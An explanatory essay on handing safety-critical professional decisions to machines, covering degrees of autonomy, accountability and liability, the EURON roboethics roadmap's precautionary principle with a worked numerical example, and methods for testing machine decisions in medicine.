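# Delegating safety-critical decisions to machines: precaution, human review and professional accountability

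## What handing a professional decision to a machine involves

Delegating a professional decision to a machine means giving it authority over something that a doctor, banker, police officer or other professional would otherwise decide. The practice is older than modern artificial intelligence. Autopilots have flown airliners for decades, and banks have long let software refuse card payments before any employee sees them. Software can now also renew prescriptions, turn down loans or disconnect a suspect computer from a hospital's network, and a wrong decision may seriously harm someone. The professional or their employer usually remains answerable for the result.

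Almost every such arrangement involves two organisations, a developer that builds the system and a deployer, such as a hospital, bank or police force, that uses it. The developer knows how the system was made and the deployer knows the patients or customers it is used on, but usually neither knows both.

### Safety-critical decisions

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or seriously injure people, destroy property or severely damage the environment. The term can also describe decisions if it is extended to cover severe financial harm. A wrongly frozen account or a reckless investment can ruin a household without physically injuring anyone, so some financial decisions belong in the same category as medical and military ones.

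The obvious measure of how critical a system is is the severity of the harm it could cause. Under American aviation guidance, the worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer the failure has to be. Makers of medical software also classify programs by severity. Under the international standard, they place a program in the strictest class if it could contribute to death or serious injury, in the middle class if it could contribute only to a less serious injury, and in the lowest if it creates no unacceptable risk. They take into account protections outside the program, such as a mechanical stop on a pump, so the same code can be more or less critical depending on what surrounds it.

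It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. A bank can release a wrongly blocked payment the next morning, but a surgeon who removes a healthy kidney cannot put it back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often AI agents, meaning AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages, do things that cannot be undone. The company, which develops the Claude models, sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents built on them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure offers limited reassurance because Claude itself classified the actions, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. Medicine and finance made up only a small share.

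The time available to correct a mistake also matters. A nurse can reverse a change to an infusion pump's setting in a second, but this helps the patient only if she notices the mistake before the drug takes effect. A wrong repeat prescription for a mild drug may leave weeks to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of researchers, raises this worry about AI agents in particular. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report predicts that greater autonomy will make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

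### Professional decisions

A professional decision is one that someone makes as a member of an occupation with its own training, ethics and discipline. Medieval Europe recognised three such occupations, divinity, medicine and law, and medicine is still the clearest example. A doctor must be licensed and competent in her field, and she owes a duty to her patient, who generally cannot judge the quality of her work. The Royal College of Physicians in London gained the power to license practitioners and punish malpractice in its 1518 charter, and modern medical regulators can restrict or end a doctor's career.

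Other fields fit the pattern less well. Many cybersecurity analysts need no licence, and soldiers answer to a chain of command and to military law. Scholars have found little evidence that licensing raises the quality of service overall, though it does let a regulator punish a professional by revoking the licence.

A machine cannot lose a professional licence. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM presentation slide with the strict rule that a computer must never make a management decision, because it can never be held accountable. Businesses and public bodies have not followed that rule. They have kept a person answerable, but how much of the decision they give to the machine varies widely.

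### Four degrees of delegation

Researchers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and notes that the car industry now has its own levels of driving automation. Four levels are enough to separate the cases that matter for professional decisions.

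At the lowest degree of delegation, the machine advises. A pharmacy's computer, for example, warns that two drugs on a prescription interact, and the pharmacist decides whether to dispense them. At the next degree, the machine acts after a person approves. Accounting software prepares the month's supplier payments and sends them when the finance manager presses a button, whether or not she has checked them.

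At the next degree, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. An airliner's autopilot holds course and altitude by itself, and either pilot can disconnect it immediately. At the highest degree, the machine acts alone and people see only a sample of what it did. A bank's fraud filter declines a payment before an analyst could open the file, and the next day analysts check some of the declined payments to see whether the filter has been too strict.

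An advisory system, such as the pharmacy's computer, makes recommendations, and a person decides each case. An autonomous system's decisions take effect without a person approving each one first. The autopilot and the fraud filter are therefore both autonomous, even if the pilots are paying close attention. The payment software falls between advisory and autonomous because it works out the whole decision, but a person must approve it before anything happens.

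In human review, a person checks the machine's decisions before or soon after they take effect, or checks only a sample of them. A reviewer who replaces the machine's decision with another overrides it. Escalation means that the machine passes a case to a person because the case falls outside set limits. For example, a fraud filter may hold every transfer above a certain sum for an analyst.

Real products often mix the degrees. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles a user can take towards an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent with an approver does routine work alone and waits for permission only in specified risky situations, so it combines two of the four degrees.

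Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can safely run by itself on a simple, narrow task. For high-stakes work that demands expertise, they recommend the least autonomous arrangement, with the user in charge throughout. Not everyone will accept that recommendation, but the distinction between autonomy and capability seems right, and it affects accountability. If a hospital's system acts alone, the hospital cannot give the system's capability as the explanation, because somebody chose to let it act alone and a regulator can ask that person why.

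People can also hand over decisions gradually. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval for each action by default. Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening. That is plausible for programmers, who can often see a mistake when the code fails to run. It is less clear that a clinician or a loan officer would catch errors in the same way, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

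### Who answers, who pays and who is to blame

Suppose a clinic lets a machine read blood results overnight and file the normal ones without a doctor seeing them. An engineer at the company that makes the machine discovers that the latest version files some dangerously high potassium results as normal. He has a release date to meet and tells nobody. A patient whose high result was filed as normal has a cardiac arrest and survives with lasting damage.

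Moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of blame or praise, falls on the engineer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person's action must be causally connected to the outcome, the person must be able to know and consider the possible consequences, and the person must be free to choose. The engineer meets all three. The clinic's medical director switched the machine on, but she does not meet the second condition because she had tested it carefully first and had no means of learning about the fault.

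The director is still accountable. Accountability means owing others an explanation for a decision and being open to sanction for it. As the doctor in charge of test results, she has to explain to the patient and the medical regulator how a machine came to file results that no one had seen, and the regulator can discipline her if the explanation is poor.

The clinic's owner, who has never seen the machine, has to pay. In this imaginary country, the law makes owners compensate patients for harm caused by their clinic's equipment, even if nobody there did anything wrong. A legal duty to compensate for harm is called liability, and it is strict liability when it does not depend on proof of fault.

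In real cases, all three often fall on one person, such as a surgeon who operates drunk and owns the practice. People use the word "responsible" for all three, which hides the differences between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that much of the writing on computing starts from his analysis.

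Where liability depends on fault, the fault is usually negligence. Negligence means owing somebody care, taking less of it than a reasonable person in the same position would, and causing harm as a result. Professionals are held to a standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done. This standard does not require perfection, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. A family doctor who sends home a patient with a rare tumour has not been negligent if a competent colleague, faced with the same symptoms, would have done the same. She probably has been negligent if she sent the patient home without opening the letter with his laboratory results.

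The standard for negligence changes as people gain experience with a technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a worm, a piece of code that copies itself, on the early internet as an experiment. It spread much faster than he expected, and he lost control of it. Nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today. But worms were almost unknown then, and Friedman, who discussed the case in 1990, asked whether the programmer had been negligent if he could not foresee the result. A doctor who relies on a new diagnostic system is in a somewhat similar position, because her colleagues may not have used it long enough to establish a practice against which a court could judge hers.

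### How learned systems differ from older automation

Older automation follows rules written by people. A programmer decides that a pump shall stop when line pressure passes a set value, and anyone who can read the code can find, question and change the rule. Such rules never guaranteed safety or made blame simple. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Investigators could find the software errors in the code, but Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, also identified inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims of reliability, and they concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

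To build a learned system, a developer collects examples, such as scans with their diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes out the system's behaviour, so the developer has to test the model to find out how it will treat a scan unlike any of the examples.

Updates make this harder for the deployer. Retraining can change many of the model's parameters at once, and a version that does better on average may do worse on a type of patient that the old version handled well. A hospital that tested its system in March may be running a different version in June under the same name.

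The reasons for a decision may also be hard to recover. A bank that refused a customer under a written rule can show him the rule. If the bank used a learned model, it has only the model's numbers and, at best, a reconstruction of how they led to the refusal. Judges in several American states have used computer-generated risk scores in parole and sentencing decisions. A 2016 investigation, which examined the scores of 7,000 defendants, showed that the judges did not fully understand how the program calculated the probabilities, partly because the company kept its algorithm secret. Complexity is a separate obstacle, because even if a court orders a company to open its files, people cannot interpret a model made of a few billion numbers by reading them.

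Training has also gone furthest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that models were still improving fast but remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that the models designed for them to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Many professional decisions are similarly hard to check. It may take years to establish whether a patient should have had an operation, and sometimes nobody ever does.

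In a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% said agents could initiate financial transactions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, December 2026). But Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reported that, among firms using agents, the share that let them make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Differences in who responded may explain part of such a steep one-month drop.

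### The order of the tasks

An organisation considering delegation faces several problems, roughly in order. It first has to decide whether to delegate at all. The EURON Roboethics Roadmap, a 2006 document by European robotics researchers, applied precautionary reasoning to this question. If the organisation goes ahead, it needs proof that the machine decides well enough, then has to give people a role and find evidence that their review works. Hospitals, banks and security forces take these steps under very different laws and pressures. The developer, the deployer and their insurers have to settle who will pay for any harm before it occurs. After something goes wrong, a court or regulator judges the professional who followed or overrode the machine, and somebody has to determine who is responsible. This is hardest when there is a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused harm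 and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame.

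## Deciding whether to delegate: the precautionary principle in the roboethics roadmap

The EURON Roboethics Roadmap came out of two meetings in Italy. In January 2004, Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist from Genoa, invited robotics researchers, philosophers, lawyers and anthropologists to Alfred Nobel's last home in Sanremo for a two-day symposium on "roboethics", a word he had coined two years earlier. Veruggio (2005) wrote in *The Birth of Roboethics* that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethical consequences of their work only after dramatic events, when an alarmed public was already calling for bans or strict controls. He wanted roboticists to start sooner. But the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who classified the attitudes at the symposium, identified a group who regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it.

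The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) then paid for a workshop in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. More than 50 people contributed to the resulting document, Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006). They looked about ten years ahead, so they left out robot consciousness and robot rights as premature. The roadmap covers the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not the question of what ethics to program into a robot. Nobody had appointed the workshop to declare principles, and the contributors described the roadmap as a preliminary release that later events would correct.

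### What the roadmap advises

Section 2.4, which fills less than a page, gives the advice on delegation. It begins with the remark that delegation to technology, with its accountability problems, is part of everyone's daily life. People already give machines responsibility for crucial aspects of their "security, health, life saving, and so on". The contributors therefore took delegation as a fact and advised professionals who work with sensitive technologies to apply the precautionary principle. They took the principle from an American statement of 1998, which holds that if an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even when scientists have not fully established the causes and effects.

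According to the section, several other rules derive from this principle: non-instrumentalisation (never treating a person merely as a tool), non-discrimination, informed consent and equity, a sense of reciprocity, and data protection. The section ends with a warning from the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini that "precaution should not produce paralysis of science and technology". The contributors agreed with him.

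The roboethics roadmap gives little guidance on applying the precautionary principle. A hospital manager deciding about a new triage system would learn from it that she should take precautions before a threat is proven, but not so many that they prevent any action. The roadmap doesn't specify how strong the evidence of a threat has to be or which precautions are enough.

Two shorter versions appeared in December 2006, Veruggio's conference paper *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* and the journal article *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), which he wrote with Fiorella Operto, a co-organiser of the Sanremo symposium. The conference paper has the same advice and derived rules as the July release, but Veruggio left out the sources of the principle and Tamburrini's name, so the warning about paralysis reads as his own belief. He also reprinted only one of the chapters on particular kinds of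 robot, the one on humanoids.

The list of delegated matters is identical in all three, and it does not include savings. "Life saving" refers to rescuing people, though it is easy to misread as "life savings", which would bring in banking. The words "and so on" leave room for finance, but the principle itself leaves less because it covers only harm to health or the environment. A bank that applies precaution to its customers' money is extending the roadmap's advice. That seems reasonable, but the bank needs to give its own reasons rather than simply cite section 2.4.

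### Health care and military robots

The chapter on health care in the July release is mostly about surgical robots, artificial limbs and machines that help disabled or elderly people. Veruggio and his contributors noted that the breakdown of a surgical robot could kill a patient, and also worried about its cost and surgeons losing some of their sense of touch. They recommended that roboticists set up a joint committee with bioethicists and that the machines have high security and reliability. Neither recommendation covers when a hospital may let a machine make a decision, probably because surgeons controlled the surgical robots of 2006 directly and delegated very little to them.

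The roboethics roadmap recommended little restraint on military robots, although the case for precaution is surely as strong there as anywhere. It anticipated robots that could not cope with the disorder of a hostile setting, unpredictable behaviour caused by machine learning, and uncertainty about who would be liable for crimes. Yet it proposed only public debate, more critical thinking among researchers on military programmes, and working groups on compliance with international rules. It did not call for a ban or a pause, and it listed among the possible benefits that an unemotional machine might behave more ethically than a soldier.

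Veruggio took a firmer position four years later in an interview, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010). He argued that in civilised societies only human beings can decide the fate of other human beings. He considered a robot's "license to kill" too serious for any one nation to grant without a thorough international debate.

The most usable precautions are in the chapter on humanoid robots. Veruggio and his contributors recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever they cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly, and that every robot have a serial number and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. These precautions would suit a prescribing program equally well. The recorder would help an investigator find out what happened when a patient received the wrong drug, and the limit would let a pharmacist take over a class of drugs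 that the program handles badly.

### Where the principle came from

Veruggio suggested in The Engineer's *Model behaviour* that the first guidelines for roboethics could simply apply what other sensitive fields already used, naming the precautionary principle and the ethical codes of professional organisations. The July release cites three sources for the principle, which differ more than a reader would expect from the citation.

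The oldest is the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the United Nations environment conference in 1992. Under its fifteenth principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The roadmap takes its wording of the precautionary principle from the Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in Wisconsin in January 1998. The roadmap quotes only the first sentence. The rest of the statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and requires an open process that includes the people it may affect and an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing. These requirements are more useful to someone deciding about a machine, because they would oblige a developer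 to produce evidence and a hospital to compare the machine with its present practice.

The third source, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), was written for regulators and is much more wary of precaution. The Commission wanted any measures regulators take to be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and consistent with similar measures already taken. It also wanted regulators to examine the potential benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, to review each measure as new scientific data come in, and to keep it only while the data remain inconclusive and the risk too high to impose on society.

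These conditions apply fairly easily to delegation. Proportionality means that a hospital should restrict a program that sets insulin doses more tightly than one that schedules appointments. Consistency means that if the hospital accepts a certain error rate from its blood analysers, it should have a reason for demanding a lower one from a machine-learning system that does similar work. Weighing costs and benefits means that it must count the patients its doctors harm now. Review means that a restriction set in the first month should not last for years merely because nobody looked at it again. The roadmap lists the Commission's document among its sources but uses none of this in section 2.4, although it would have filled most of the gaps there.

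| Formulation | When it applies | What it requires | Who has to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Governments may not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Not specified |
| Wingspread, first sentence (quoted in the roadmap) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | People should take precautions | Not specified |
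| Wingspread, full statement (1998) | The same | Precautions, an open process and a comparison of all alternatives | Whoever proposes the activity |
| European Commission (2000) | A possible danger that science cannot yet settle | Proportionate, consistent measures, with costs weighed and regular review | Decided case by case |

The last column matters most to developers and deployers. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's document, European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. Under the precautionary principle, regulators may also require a producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but they must decide this case by case and cannot extend the requirement to all products.

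### Do the other rules follow from precaution?

Informed consent does not seem to derive from the precautionary principle, which deals with scientific uncertainty. Surgeons have known the risks of removing an appendix for generations, yet they need the patient's consent just as much as they would for a less understood operation. The usual basis for this duty is that a competent adult has authority over her own body. Consent and precaution can even conflict. A dying man may want a device he knows is untested, and a regulator may refuse to allow it as a precaution.

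Non-discrimination fits no better, and the contributors may have confused two meanings of the word. The European Commission required precautionary measures to be non-discriminatory, meaning that regulators should treat comparable cases alike. It was worried about protectionism disguised as precaution. That rule doesn't help a patient for whom a diagnostic system works badly because the developer had few pictures of skin like hers. Data protection fits better. A clinic that keeps fewer records because nobody can foresee how someone might misuse them is taking a precaution in the ordinary sense.

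The July release suggests a different origin for these rules. Consent, non-discrimination and privacy all appear two pages earlier in a separate list of principles for roboethics that does not mention precaution, and most of that list matches the headings of UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics. In their later interview, Veruggio and Operto similarly said that roboethics takes its principles from established fields of applied ethics, such as bioethics and computer ethics. The derived rules are therefore better read as separate duties that apply alongside precaution.

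The difference has practical consequences. Suppose a clinic tells patients, purely as a precaution, that a machine reads their scans. Once large trials show that the machine is safe, the clinic no longer has a reason to tell them. But if patients have a right to know who or what decides about their treatment, the clinic must keep telling them however good the machine becomes.

### Weak and strong versions

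Philosophers and lawyers usually divide precautionary principles into weak and strong ones. Under a weak version, such as Rio's, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. A hospital may require a doctor to check a new machine's decisions even if no study has shown that the machine harms anyone, and the developer cannot object merely that the evidence is incomplete. Under a strong version, which the full Wingspread statement comes close to, nobody may go ahead with a risky activity until its proponent has shown that it is safe. The hospital would then have to leave the machine off until the developer had shown that the machine is safe.

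The weak version of the precautionary principle permits precautions but does not tell the hospital when to take them, so two managers who accept it can reach opposite decisions. The strong version gives a definite answer but sets a standard that almost nothing could meet, because no one can prove that a learned system, or a medical school graduate, will never harm a patient.

The roadmap's sentence is stronger than the Rio Declaration's because people "should" take precautions against any threat of harm, even a minor one, but it is weaker than the full Wingspread statement because it does not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

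### Refusing can also cause harm

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection to the principle, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He considered the weak version sensible but argued that the strong version rules out every option, including the precaution itself. For example, regulators who delay a new drug until they are sure it is safe protect patients from its side effects, but some patients whom the drug would have saved may die waiting. Because approval and delay could both cause harm, the strong version rules out both.

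Sunstein thought people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They mind a loss from something new more than they value a gain they have never had, and they overestimate dangers that come easily to mind. Both habits bias them against machines. A fatal dose from a prescribing program would be in the newspapers, while doctors at the end of a night shift have always made mistakes, and few people think of those mistakes as the result of a decision not to automate.

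The sentence in the roadmap is open to this objection because it applies to any activity that threatens human health. That includes leaving a hospital's decisions with doctors, which sometimes injures people. One could limit the principle to new activities, but one would then have to explain why a patient should prefer an injury from an established practice to an injury from a new one.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), tried to defend the principle by narrowing it. He accepted that it would be unreasonable to avoid the worst possible outcome in every decision. He argued that doing so is reasonable when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He took these conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and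 added that the unacceptable outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by imagining a far-fetched disaster. Under these conditions, caution sacrifices little that they value and may prevent a catastrophe, so the principle clearly favours the cautious option.

Daniel Steel replied to Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that anyone using the principle must first specify how severe a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to require a precaution. They must then apply the same standard to the precaution itself and, if the standard rules it out, drop that combination of standard and precaution. Steel called this requirement consistency. He added a second, efficiency, which says that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. The principle then no longer forbids everything, because any version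 that did would be inconsistent.

### A worked choice

An example with numbers makes the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose doctors in a hospital decide on a certain treatment, and 5 in every 1,000 patients come to harm. A developer offers a machine that would make the decision instead. The evidence so far suggests that between 1 and 7 in 1,000 would come to harm with the machine, and nobody can say which figure in that range is more likely.

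| | Harmed if the machine is good | Harmed if the machine is bad | Midpoint | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Refuse | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A manager who compares the midpoints of the ranges, 4 and 5, delegates, while one who wants to avoid the worst case compares 7 with 5 and refuses. A third manager tries to minimise her largest possible regret, meaning the number of patients harmed because she chose the wrong option. If she delegates and the machine is bad, her regret is 7 minus 5, or 2 patients. If she refuses and the machine would have been good, it is 5 minus 1, or 4 patients. She therefore delegates, because that limits her regret to 2 patients.

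When the present rate of harm is known and lies inside the machine's range, the midpoint and the largest regret always favour the same option. Here, the midpoint favours delegation if half the sum of 1 and 7 is less than 5, and regret favours it if 7 minus 5 is less than 5 minus 1. Both conditions are equivalent to 1 plus 7 being less than twice 5. The third manager's choice therefore adds no independent support to the first's, and the two should not be counted as separate votes against the second.

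Using the midpoint also assumes that the good and bad machines are equally likely. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is bad. The expected number of patients harmed under delegation is then 1 × (1 − *p*) + 7 × *p* = 1 + 6*p*, which is below 5 as long as *p* is below two thirds. A manager who wants to minimise expected harm should therefore refuse to delegate only if she thinks the bad machine is more than twice as likely as the good one. Asking an engineer whether it is that likely is more useful than asking whether the machine is safe.

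The case for refusing also depends on treating the doctors' figure as certain, but few hospitals know how many patients their own decisions harm. If the true figure could be anywhere between 3 and 8, the worst case is 8 without the machine and 7 with it, so even the most cautious manager would delegate. This example illustrates Sunstein's objection, and it suggests that a hospital should measure how much harm its present practice causes before debating whether to change it.

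Gardiner's conditions weigh against deciding by the worst case here. The manager lacks probabilities, but she should care a great deal about possibly reducing the number of harmed patients from 5 to 1, and 7 is hardly an unacceptable catastrophe if she has been accepting 5. The worst case would matter more if a single software error could make the bad machine poison a whole ward in one night. Unlike doctors, who make their mistakes separately, identical copies of a program can all make the same mistake at once, so a manager should find out whether such an event is possible before she relies on averages.

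On Steel's account, the result depends on the threshold. If any realistic harm to patients is enough to require a precaution, refusing fails the test as well, because 5 patients still come to harm. If only a rise above the present rate counts, the hospital can refuse consistently, but this threshold gives the existing arrangement a special status that needs a defence. One possible defence is that a machine could spare the 5 patients whom the doctors would have harmed but injure 4 others who would have been safe. People disagree about whether injuring different patients counts against the machine when fewer are harmed overall.

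The manager may also be able to delegate in stages. Suppose the hospital treats 10,000 such patients a year. Refusing leaves 50 of them harmed, and delegating every case leaves between 10 and 70. The hospital could instead use the machine for the first 1,000 patients and then decide about the other 9,000. If the machine is bad, it harms 7 patients and the doctors harm 45 of the rest, so the worst case falls from 70 to 52. The best case is still 10, because the hospital would keep using a good machine. This assumes that the hospital can learn the machine's true rate of harm from 1,000 patients. That many would usually be enough to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 7 in 1,000, but not 4 from 5, so a real trial would have to be larger. Still, a staged start that the hospital can stop seems to answer both Sunstein and Tamburrini better than a simple yes or no. Utah's pilot of automated prescription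 renewals also began in stages.

### What later documents kept

Eleven years after the Genoa workshop, the European Parliament took up the subject in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). This resolution of 16 February 2017 asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots, including rules on liability and possibly a legal status for the most advanced robots as "electronic persons". Sources report a large majority but disagree on the count. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions.

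Members of the European Parliament proposed a charter in an annex, with one code of conduct for robotics engineers and another for research ethics committees. The engineers' code kept the precautionary principle, under which researchers should anticipate the safety effects of their work and take precautions in proportion to the level of protection, while encouraging progress for the benefit of society. The proportionality comes from the Commission's 2000 approach, and the clause about encouraging progress serves the same purpose as Tamburrini's warning. But the code was voluntary, and EU Reporter noted that the Commission could decline the Parliament's recommendations as long as it gave reasons.

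Researchers returned to the roadmap in September 2023, at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, presented the seminar as a contribution to the work that the EURON roadmap had begun. They dated that roadmap to January 2007, half a year after its release in July 2006. The full result appeared in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the EURON roadmap's most important choice, to hold people responsible rather than machines. It also keeps dignity, privacy and autonomy, in a longer list of values that includes safety, fairness and accountability.

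The precautionary principle is not among those values. Araiza-Illan and colleagues instead make the more specific recommendation that an accountable independent organisation verify a robot before deployment, using seven procedures that include practical tests under normal and abnormal conditions, an examination of the software and a review of the risk assessment. They also want someone to be accountable for every later change to the hardware or software. For a hospital manager this is a clear improvement on section 2.4, because she can check whether these things have been done. However, section 2.4 concerned machines in general, while the newer roadmap defines robots as physical devices. It excludes software-only systems such as language models, and therefore most of the programs that now grade loans or renew prescriptions.

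Araiza-Illan and colleagues give an example that bears directly on the choice between 1 and 7. They compare two systems for locating a vehicle. The first works well 99% of the time but cannot predict its failures. The second works well only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures as they happen. The first system therefore gives the vehicle a wrong position without warning 1% of the time, and the second only about 0.1% of the time. The second is safer despite its worse average, provided that the vehicle can respond safely to a reported failure, for example by stopping or handing over to a driver. A hospital could make the same comparison between a machine that is usually right and one that can identify the patients it should pass to a doctor.

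The newer roadmap has no rule for choosing between options when the evidence is uncertain. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list trade-offs between conflicting goals and values among the field's more urgent gaps, assign the problem mainly to policy experts and regulators, and expect an answer only in the long term.

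## Testing whether the machine decides well enough

The hospital manager who had to choose between 5 harmed patients in every 1,000 and somewhere from 1 to 7 would find the choice much easier if the range were narrower, and testing can narrow it. Most developers will bring some test results. Before looking at them, she should decide which task and patients the machine is for, what to compare it with, which outcome matters, and how much serious error she will accept. If she decides afterwards, she will be tempted to pick whatever makes the results look good.

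### What to settle before the test

"Prescribing" is too broad a task to test. An example of a testable task is renewing an unchanged dose of a blood-pressure drug for adults who are not pregnant and had a normal kidney test in the past year. This is narrow enough that a tester can collect suitable cases and the machine can pass all others to a doctor.

The definition also limits how far the results apply. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's system AMIE questioned 100 patients of a Boston clinic before their urgent appointments. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English. These were sensible precautions for a first study, but a clinic that wanted to use AMIE for all its patients would have to test it on the excluded groups.

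The result of a test can depend on whom the machine is compared with. Suppose a machine misses 7 cancers in 100, the average specialist in the country misses 10 and the best misses 4. The average specialist is usually the fairest comparison, because a patient who arrives on a random day gets roughly that quality of care. But a hospital whose own specialists miss only 4 would harm its patients by switching to the machine, so hospitals should measure how well their own staff perform. The best specialist is the right comparison only for patients who would see her. If a hospital with average doctors required the machine to match her, it would reject the machine and continue to miss 10 cancers in 100.

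In a village with no doctor, the alternative to the machine may be no medical care at all. A machine can easily look good in that comparison, and a health ministry that accepts it may stop trying to recruit doctors. The machine could still do worse than no care by giving dangerous drugs to people who would have recovered without treatment, so the test has to include those people.

A machine may also be compared with a team. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. The researchers also compared it with the second reader and the consensus decision, because outperforming the first reader does not show that the system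 outperforms a service that uses all three.

Patients care most about death and lasting injury, which researchers can sometimes measure directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 patients in which doctors received a warning when software predicted from a heart trace that a patient was likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with warnings, compared with 4.3% in the group without. Such trials are large and expensive, and many things besides the machine affect who dies. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the machine and outcomes that matter more to patients.

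The tolerable rate of error is partly a moral choice, which is a good reason to state it as a number in advance. Many trials test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. The British researchers chose a margin of 5%. The machine correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer and the first reader 95.2%. That difference is within the margin, but it would mean about 900 more false alarms per 100,000 women without cancer. A manager should therefore check the margin before relying on a finding of non-inferiority. A small trial that merely found no significant difference is even weaker evidence, because a small enough trial would miss almost any difference.

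### Why agreement with professionals is weak evidence

The easiest test is to give the machine past cases and count how often it agrees with the professionals who handled them. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with intensive-care physicians this way, and the developer of Utah's prescription-renewal system did something similar with 500 cases. Measuring agreement helps rule out bad machines early, but it gives little information about how safe a good machine is.

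Suppose doctors make a yes-or-no decision about 1,000 patients and get 50 wrong. A machine agrees with them on 960 patients, or 96%. If the machine was right in all 40 disagreements, it made only 10 errors. If it was wrong in all 40, it made 90 errors, because it also made the doctors' 50. So with 96% agreement, the machine could make a fifth as many errors as the doctors or almost twice as many. Investigating the 40 disagreements would show whether the machine or the doctors made fewer errors, but would not uncover the errors they share. Shared errors are likely if the machine learned from doctors' past decisions. For example, if the doctors tend to dismiss an unusual symptom of heart attack in women, the machine will probably learn to dismiss it too.

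Agreement with written guidelines has similar weaknesses. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to advise on treatment. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8%. Presumably a treatment plan can follow the guidelines overall and still include a harmful recommendation.

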